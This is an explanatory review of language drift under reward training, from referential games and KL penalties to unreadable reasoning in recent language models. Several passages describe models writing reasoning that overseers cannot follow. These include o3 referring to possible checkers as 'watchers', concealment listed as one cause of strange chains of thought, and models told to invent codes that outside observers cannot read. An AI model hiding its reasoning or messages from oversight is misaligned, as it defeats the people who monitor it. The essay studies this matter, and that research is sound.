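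Lowe and colleagues also tested an ideal case, in which the invented languages had the same structure as the target language and differed only in word order and in which word stood for which property. Agents that started from these languages still needed three times as many examples as agents that started with lessons.

In the game with English captions, when agents had one block of lessons followed by one block of practice, the practice undid part of what they had learned. Alternating between the two worked better. Each round of practice usually lowered the listener's score on English, and the next round of lessons raised it above its previous level. The researchers describe practice as a form of regularisation, since it rules out languages that fit the examples but fail at the task. The results improved further when they trained 50 agents separately and then taught a single new agent to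 imitate all of them.

### Seeded iterated learning

Alternation requires a supply of human examples throughout training. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, found a way to do without them after the start, by adapting iterated learning. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Copy the current speaker, the student, to make a teacher.
2. Let the teacher practise the task with a listener, which improves its score and starts to distort its English.
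3. Have the teacher write messages for many inputs, and train the student briefly to imitate them.
4. Let the student's listener adjust to the new messages.

Classic iterated learning starts each generation from random weights, which would erase the agents' English. Resetting the student to the original English-speaking agent each time kept the task score low. The student therefore continues from its own previous state. As in Ren and colleagues' version, a student that imitates its teacher only briefly should learn the regular parts of the teacher's language more readily than the rest. In most rounds, a language model did score the student's English as more natural than its teacher's.

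Lu and colleagues tested the method on the French–English–German game, using Gumbel-softmax instead of REINFORCE. In the rows with human examples, the first translator kept training on its original data, weighted as shown.

| Training | English (BLEU) | German (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 29.39 | 15.68 |
| Task only | 14.50 | 27.11 |
| Task only, English no longer than the reference length | 23.41 | 26.94 |
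| Task with human examples, weight 1 | 29.73 | 27.35 |
| Task with human examples, weight 5 | 30.84 | 24.64 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.40 | 28.29 |

Seeded iterated learning produced the best German and kept the English score where it started. But its German score was less than one point higher than that of training with human examples at a weight of 1, which produced messages that matched the photographs slightly better. The main advantage of seeded iterated learning is that it doesn't need to reuse the human data.

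The measure of English can exaggerate drift, because the score also falls when messages are too long. In the third row, limiting message length recovered nine points, so overlong messages caused much of the apparent collapse in the second row. Lee and colleagues also limited length in their game but still saw a drop of 15 points. Their noisier training method may explain part of the difference.

Some drift remained with seeded iterated learning, which produced "a man that the datawall of the datad" for a caption about a man in a harness climbing a rock wall. When the researchers stopped the cycle and continued with ordinary practice, the English score fell sharply while the German score kept rising. So the method has to keep undoing the drift, because it doesn't make English a stable solution to the game.

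Human judges compared some of the English translations in pairs. They preferred those from seeded iterated learning to the original translator's 60% of the time when they could see the French, but preferred the original translator's 59% of the time when they saw only the English. Neither result is statistically clear, but the reversal is consistent with the original translator writing smoother sentences and the trained version writing more accurate ones.

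### More partners

Two agents can develop a private language because nobody else has to understand them. In *Community Regularization of Visually-Grounded Dialog*, Agarwal, Gurumurthy and colleagues (2018) therefore gave some agents several partners. All the agents first learned from human dialogues. Then a questioner that had read only a photograph's caption asked ten questions, an answerer that could see the photograph replied, and both earned reward as the questioner's idea of the scene improved.

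A single pair of agents, one questioner and one answerer, drifted badly from English, and one of their exchanges began "do you recognize the guy and age is the adult?" In the communities, either one questioner talked to three answerers or three questioners talked to one answerer. Sixty-one people ranked the dialogues of four systems from 1 (best) to 4, and the table gives the average ranks.

| System | Relevance of questions | Grammar of questions | Relevance of answers | Grammar of answers |
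|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human dialogues only, no reward | 1.97 | 2.16 | 2.09 | 2.20 |
| One questioner, one answerer | 3.57 | 3.67 | 3.77 | 3.75 |
| One questioner, three answerers | 2.20 | 2.24 | 2.28 | 2.05 |
| Three questioners, one answerer | 2.24 | 1.91 | 1.84 | 1.98 |

The communities' English was about as good as that of agents never trained on reward, and the communities identified the photographs about as well as the single pair did.

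Part of this improvement may have come from the duplicated agents having less practice, and so less opportunity to drift. The program picked one of the three questioners or answerers at random for each batch of photographs, and total training time was the same for all groups, so each of the three practised only about a third as much as it would have in a single pair. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agent without duplicates practised the full amount and still kept its English.

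Extra partners discourage private meanings, much as the third agent did in Kondylidis and colleagues' game with the switch, but they don't tie the shared language to English. If every agent in a community started calling children "punks", none of them would lose reward.

### A price on leaving the starting model

The most widely used safeguard in training language models puts the original language into the objective itself. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write it as

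J(π) = E[ r(x) ] − β · D(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model, x is a message, r(x) is its reward and β sets the price of drift. The average E is over messages from π, and D is the KL divergence, which is the average of log [ π(x) / π₀(x) ] over the same messages.

Without the penalty, the best strategy is to put all the probability on whichever message earns the most, even if another earns almost as much. With it, the best model has a simple form, for which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Define

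π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp( r(x)/β ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x) = β · log [ π*(x) / π₀(x) ] + β · log Z

If we put this into J, the terms with π₀ cancel and leave

J(π) = β · log Z − β · D(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best model. It gives each message its starting probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Korbak and colleagues compare this to updating a belief, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

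Take a speaker that calls red things A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. If both words earn the same reward, both probabilities grow by the same factor, and rescaling puts them back at 0.9 and 0.1. This is what the penalty adds to ordinary reward, under which all equally successful codes are equally good. Now suppose that B earns 0.1 more. With β = 0.1, B's advantage is exp(0.1/0.1) = 2.718, and its new probability is

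0.1 × 2.718 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 2.718) = 0.23

With β = 0.01, the advantage is exp(10), or about 22,000, and B's probability is over 0.999. β therefore determines whether the same small gain slightly shifts the speaker's usage or almost completely replaces the old word.

B becomes more common than A when its extra reward exceeds β · ln 9, or about 2.2β. A word that starts out rarer needs a larger extra reward. If the starting translator used "punk" for one child in a million, the word would need almost 14β to become as common as "child".

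This penalty is stricter than a reward for fluent English or Havrylov and Titov's penalty because the starting model sees the same input as the model in training. If the starting captioner rarely calls red balls blue, the penalty for that mistake would be large. Lu and colleagues found that a KL penalty made both the English and the German worse than using no penalty, but they measured divergence from a language model of image captions that never saw the French. Their result is therefore only weak evidence about a penalty tied to the starting translator.

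Reranking is similar to the penalty. If a speaker draws 20 samples and keeps the one with the highest reward, it keeps B whenever B appears, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88. The penalty would give B the same probability with β at about 0.024. Yang (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, proved that the two methods become equivalent for long messages under simplifying assumptions, including that tokens are independent of each other. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, extended the result to messages in which tokens depend on earlier ones. Choosing among 20 samples can make a message at most 20 times as likely as before, however much reward it earns, while a fixed β sets no such limit.

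### What the penalty leaves unchecked

The derivation assumes a fixed reward for each message, but in a game the reward depends on a partner that is also learning. Once the listener begins to interpret B as red, B brings a higher reward, so the speaker uses it more and the listener gets more practice with it. The penalty slows this cycle but doesn't necessarily stop it. A stronger penalty has a drawback, since limiting drift also limits the reward a model can reach, as Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*. They also prove that rewarding only answers permits unlimited drift, while supervised training doesn't.

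Agents can also give sentences private meanings while staying close to the starting model. Suppose two captions are true of both pictures, and the starting model uses each half the time. The agents agree to use one caption when the target is the darker picture and the other when it is the lighter one. If the reward is 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one, their average reward rises from 0.5 to 1. The divergence from the starting model is only ln 2, or 0.69, so the gain in reward exceeds the divergence penalty at any β below 0.72. Every sentence is still true and in ordinary English, as with "Mike has a hat".

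The penalty also doesn't measure whether a message is accurate. If the starting captioner calls foxes dogs 90% of the time, and the reward is the same for either word, the trained captioner will go on doing so. If the reward favours "fox", the penalty discourages the correction just as it would discourage a new mistake. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) reports the same effect in language models that learned from examples with an added KL penalty. The penalty pulled their behaviour back towards the starting model whether the change had been harmful or beneficial.

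## Do today's language models lose the meanings of their words under reward?

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers often train these reasoning models on problems with checkable answers, such as maths, and reward them when the final answer is right. They don't reward the reasoning text itself, so the reward doesn't require its words to keep their ordinary meanings.

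Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a well-documented example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They took a model that had learned to predict text, mainly in Chinese and English, and trained it with reinforcement learning without first showing it any worked solutions. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right and the output was in the required format. The model's score on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

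*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer account of the same work, explains the method. The model wrote 16 solutions to each question, and the training program compared each solution's reward r with the rest of the group:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, each right one gets an advantage (A) of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes every token (a word or part of one) in the right solutions more likely, including any stray Chinese word or pointless repetition. If all 16 are right, every A is 0 and the reward has no effect, however odd the wording.

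Rewarding a model for the answer it gives after writing out its reasoning resembles a game between a speaker and a listener. The model sees the question and writes the reasoning as the speaker, then reads the reasoning and gives the answer as the listener. Both roles share the reward. If "punk" came to mean "child" in both roles, as it did for the translation models that Lee and colleagues trained, the reward would stay the same.

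The comparison is imperfect, though, because this listener can also see the question and so may not need the message. When it writes the answer, it can also use the network's internal states from earlier in the text, not just the words.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with a weak KL penalty (coefficient 0.001). The researchers replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the model could move far from its starting point in short stages over 10,400 steps.

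Other developers may also reward the reasoning text, sometimes by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses one such case at OpenAI.

### Mixed languages

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers began with thousands of readable examples and added a reward for language consistency:

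reward = words in the target language / all words

A text with 190 English words and 10 Chinese ones would get a reward of 0.95. The researchers tested this reward on a smaller model with seven billion parameters. Without it, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. Language consistency held steady when the reward was added, while maths scores were comparable and coding scores were slightly lower.

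Sullivan and Koller cite this as evidence that keeping language readable harms performance, but the drop was small and appeared on only one of two benchmarks. Comparing the full-sized models is also inconclusive. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than DeepSeek-R1-Zero on AIME (79.8% against 77.9%) and lower on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%), but their training differed in many other ways.

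Like the language-model reward that Lee and colleagues used, the consistency reward doesn't check what words mean.

Words can keep their meanings when a model mixes languages. *The Unintelligibility is Ours*, an essay about DeepSeek V3.2's reasoning, gives an example in which the Chinese for "at least" appears among English words with its ordinary meaning. Sullivan and Koller are unsure how far such mixing counts as drift, because bilingual people do it too.

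It is also unclear whether mixing languages helps models reason. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that the model QwQ-32B-preview mixed languages in 77.4% of its answers to Chinese maths problems and 0.6% of its answers to English ones. The model switched slightly more often in longer reasoning, which the paper interprets as a strategy for harder problems. But *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) found that denser switching had no significant effect on accuracy.

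### Reasoning that people can't follow

Some reasoning text is much stranger. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes OpenAI's o3 writing "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". In other passages, o3 used "watchers" for people who might be checking its work, which is unusual but easy to understand.

The essay lists six possible causes of such text. The model may have found a more efficient language, or its words may have drifted because nothing kept them stable. The odd words may also be useless habits that happened to occur in successful solutions, or they may help the model break out of a repetitive line of thought. Finally, the text may come from deliberate concealment or from conflicting tendencies within the model.

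One way to test whether the odd words carry part of the reasoning or are only habits is to delete them and see whether performance falls sharply. According to Sullivan and Koller, Jose (2025) found that deleting illegible passages harmed performance considerably.

But this doesn't prove that the passages meant anything. Jozdien, who was finishing a paper on the subject, suggested in a comment on 1a3orn's essay that odd words might help just by giving the network more computation steps. Deleting the passages also leaves text unlike what the model normally produces, which could itself lower performance.

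In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026), researchers prompted models to compress passages into text full of abbreviations and symbols. People found this text hard to read, but language models could still use it to answer questions and recover details. So text that people can't follow may still carry a lot of information.

*The Unintelligibility is Ours* argues that much strange reasoning imitates human shorthand. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, shortened "Dog" to "Dg" in a puzzle about animals, although "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two. A longer passage in this shorthand took 92 tokens, and the same passage with full words took 89. A language invented for efficiency should use fewer tokens than full words do. The essay also describes a Chinese phrase with one character replaced by another that sounds the same, a mistake people make when they type Chinese phonetically.

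This is good evidence about shorthand, but o3's use of "illusions" doesn't resemble the shorthand in people's notes. In the discussion under the essay, one participant cites an analysis in which "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common in a model's reasoning as in ordinary web text. Another, who helped analyse o3, says that the heavy repetition came almost entirely from safety training late in the process, but that words had already taken on new meanings during earlier training on reward.

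Others reply that models from most other companies are much easier to read, including some that are more capable than o3. The disagreement is hard to resolve because companies rarely disclose whether they have trained the reasoning text. A newer model can also mix languages more than an older one. According to figures quoted in the same discussion, 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% of GPT-5's. The non-Latin words often made sense in context.

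*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) examines how useful a model's reasoning is to a weaker model. The researchers collected 84,396 reasoning texts from 12 open models, gave progressively longer excerpts to small models and checked whether the small models could finish the problems. More accurate models tended to write less useful reasoning, but the correlation was weak (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate at 81%, came 11th of 12 for usefulness, while Kimi K2 Thinking, joint third for accuracy at 70%, came first. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that words have changed their meanings, because a text in perfect English that skips steps would also score badly.

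Whatever its cause, illegible reasoning makes models harder to oversee.

### What a reward for answers permits

Sullivan and Koller approach the problem mathematically. For a question x, they treat a model π as a probability distribution over pairs of a reasoning text z and an answer y. They compare it with P, the distribution of what people would write, and define language drift as

LD(π) = E[ D( P(z, y | x) ‖ π(z, y | x) ) ]

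where D is the KL divergence and E is an average over questions. Nobody can calculate P, but the theorems only need it to exist and to stay fixed.

The order of the two distributions matters because this definition averages over what people write, while the usual KL penalty averages over what the model writes. Drift is therefore large when the model hardly ever writes something that people do write, even if everything it does write is ordinary English.

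According to one theorem, a reward for answers alone permits unlimited drift. The proof uses a series of models. Each behaves like the starting model some of the time, and otherwise writes the text that people would be least likely to write, followed by the best answer. Later models in the series write this unlikely text more often. Their average reward never falls below the starting model's, because only the answers count, but their drift grows without limit.

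The theorem shows only what is possible under this reward. Sullivan and Koller count any series of models as a training run if the average reward never falls, including series that no learning method would produce. They say that the reward allows drift without causing it, and they cite work suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

Supervised training, by contrast, keeps drift below a finite limit. The training examples contain reasoning as well as answers, so the model's score falls if it gives their wording too little probability. The limit can still be high, because it depends on the starting model and on how far the examples differ from human language. If the examples used "punks" to mean children, the model would learn to do the same.

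### Does limiting drift limit reward?

Raising any finite limit on a model's drift provably allows it to earn a higher average reward. To earn the most, the model must always give the answer most likely to be correct. But people sometimes give other answers, and a model's drift is infinite if it assigns zero probability to something people write.

This holds even if the model's reasoning stays in plain English. Suppose people solving a problem always write "3 DVDs plus 4 DVDs makes 7 DVDs", then give the answer 7 in 90% of cases and carelessly put 8 in the other 10%. A model writes the same sentence every time but gives the answer 8 with probability e. Its drift is

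LD = 0.9 · ln[ 0.9 / (1 − e) ] + 0.1 · ln( 0.1 / e )

| Chance that the model answers 8 | Average reward | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, like people | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| One in a million | 0.999999 | 1.06 |
| One in 10¹⁰⁰ | Almost exactly 1 | 22.7 |
| Zero | 1 | Infinite |

Drift grows without limit down the table, even though the model only becomes more careful. Its reasoning never changes, and no word acquires a new meaning.

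Sullivan and Koller anticipate part of this objection. They accept that drift can come entirely from the answers but argue that it still counts as language drift. Their example is a task so hard that people usually write faulty reasoning and then a wrong answer. If a model kept writing the same faulty reasoning but gave the right answer, they say, the reasoning would no longer mean what it used to.

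That is sometimes true. If a model's reasoning always ended with "32", its answer was always 42, and it got the answer from that ending, then "32" would have come to stand for 42. In the DVD example, however, the answers changed to fit the ordinary meaning of the text better than people's do. A different answer after the same text therefore doesn't show that the text's meaning has changed.

The model might also have worked out its answer without relying on the text. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study by Weiyan Shi and colleagues in which 30–60% of reasoning steps had little effect on models' answers to maths questions. If "32" had no influence on the answer 42, it was a mistake in the text.

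A model can also succeed at the hard task by writing correct reasoning in ordinary English. Under the definition, this is also drift, because the model avoids the mistakes that people usually make. If people were right 1% of the time and a model 99% of the time, the model's drift would be at least 4.5, even if every sentence it wrote were clear and true.

The theorem is therefore valid, but it covers much more than loss of meaning. It doesn't support the paper's suggestion that making reasoning easier to monitor must harm performance. In this mathematical setting, limiting drift in the reasoning text alone wouldn't limit the reward, because the best model can write any text before the right answer, including exactly what people would write.

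Real models are more constrained, since they often need the text to find the answer. Keeping it readable may well lower their reward, but experiments would have to measure by how much. Even as the paper defines it, the loss may be tiny. In the DVD example, a limit of 1.06 would lose one answer in a million. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they don't know how quickly the attainable reward rises with drift, and none of their experiments tests this theorem.

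### Small models trained in two ways

They compared drift under reward with drift under supervised training. They trained three small models that had learned only to predict text (Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B) on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems with worked solutions. Each model had five runs with a reward for right answers and five with supervised training on the solutions.

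The researchers couldn't calculate drift, so they measured how easy the reasoning was to follow. They cut each text off at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. Three other small language models read each fragment without the question and guessed the first model's answer, whether or not it was correct.

Each number in the table's last two columns is the area under a curve of differences across the ten fragments. A negative number means that reasoning was harder to follow after training on reward than after supervised training. In the last column, the readers were the same kind of model from the other runs with the same training method, rather than outside models.

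| Model | Right before training | Right after reward | Right after supervised training | Difference for outside readers | Difference for other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.56 |

The first column counts a problem as solved if either the first or the last answer was right. Before training, the models often answered the question and then wrote new questions, which made the last answer wrong. Qwen's last answer was right only 20% of the time, so about two-thirds of its improvement could come from learning to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma had to learn more about solving the problems than Qwen did.

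Reward made Llama's and Gemma's reasoning harder to follow, but not Qwen's, even when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy. The researchers conclude that drift occurs when a model has to discover new behaviour instead of drawing on what it can already do. This is plausible, but they compared only three models, and Qwen also differs from the other two in size and earlier training.

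The examples show how mild the drift was. After training on reward, Llama wrote in one problem that "the total cost of the dog is $100", when $100 was the price of grooming the dog. In another problem, Gemma had to add Lily's 50 friends to Amy's 70. It wrote that Lily's total was 50 + 50 = 100, then added 20 to get the correct answer of 120.

It is hard to tell from such cases whether a word has changed its meaning or the model has made a mistake. Supervised training produced nonsense too, including "10 - 15 = 5". The supervised models had learned to imitate the clear, compact solutions in GSM8K, so their text may have been easier to follow because of its style.

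The researchers checked whether the models used their reasoning. When they replaced a model's reasoning with a text of similar length about another problem, the model became less likely to give its original answer, usually by a third or more in the runs trained on reward. This makes it less likely that these models ignored what they wrote.

Sullivan and Koller also conclude that separate runs drifted in different directions, because Llama and Gemma models trained on reward understood each other less well than supervised ones did. This would fit the private codes that pairs of agents develop in referential games. But supervised runs all imitate the same solutions, so one would expect them to understand each other. The disadvantage of training on reward was also smaller for readers from other runs than for outside readers, which suggests that the runs may have shared some habits. A more direct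 test would be whether a model follows its own reasoning better than another run's.

### Models that write for each other

When language models work together, they read one another's messages. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* that human language suits such agents badly, because putting a network's internal state into words loses information.

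In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that handle both text and images could do better with codes of their own. A sender and a receiver saw the same ten pictures, and the receiver had to identify the target from the sender's description. Using only instructions, with no training or reward, the researchers asked for ordinary language, a concise code, or a code that an outside observer couldn't understand.

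The models sometimes invented words without being asked. When GPT-4o had to describe a picture in one word, it invented 14% of its words for everyday photographs and 64% of its words for computer-generated shapes. Some, such as "Surfdog", were easy to interpret, but others, such as "blorple", were not.

When asked for a concise code, GPT-4o identified flags correctly 89% of the time with descriptions of about ten characters, compared with 79% in ordinary language. A receiver that didn't know about the code did 10 to 15 percentage points worse on flags and 30 to 40 points worse on shapes.

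In one version of the secret-code task, the sender and receiver each made up a code from the same pictures without seeing the other's. Surprisingly, two copies of GPT-4o still succeeded up to 71% of the time on flags and 60% on photographs, where guessing would give 10%. The best pairs of different models did about 30 percentage points worse. When the sender shared its code with the receiver, mixed pairs closed much of the gap.

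Two copies of a model given similar instructions probably come up with similar words, so they can partly understand each other without any history of communication. Lewis's players need repeated games to settle on a convention, but these agents got much of theirs from sharing weights. The study shows that language models can use words in new ways when told to, but not that they lose the usual meanings or that reward would lead them to invent such codes.

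Training can also encourage new conventions while keeping them understandable. Vaduguru and colleagues (2026) trained language models to form conventions with a partner during a conversation, as people do when they shorten a long description of a figure to a word or two. According to Sullivan and Koller, the training aimed at efficient communication with people and used preference training, in which a model learns which of two outputs is better. Carmeli and colleagues note that the method needed to optimise for both success and short messages. Rewarding success alone would not encourage shorter descriptions, and if only length counted, the shortest message would always be best.

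In this kind of training, a new use of a word helps only if the partner understands it, so Sullivan and Koller think the training can't produce arbitrary drift. A reward for final answers includes no such check, because only the model that wrote the reasoning has to understand it.
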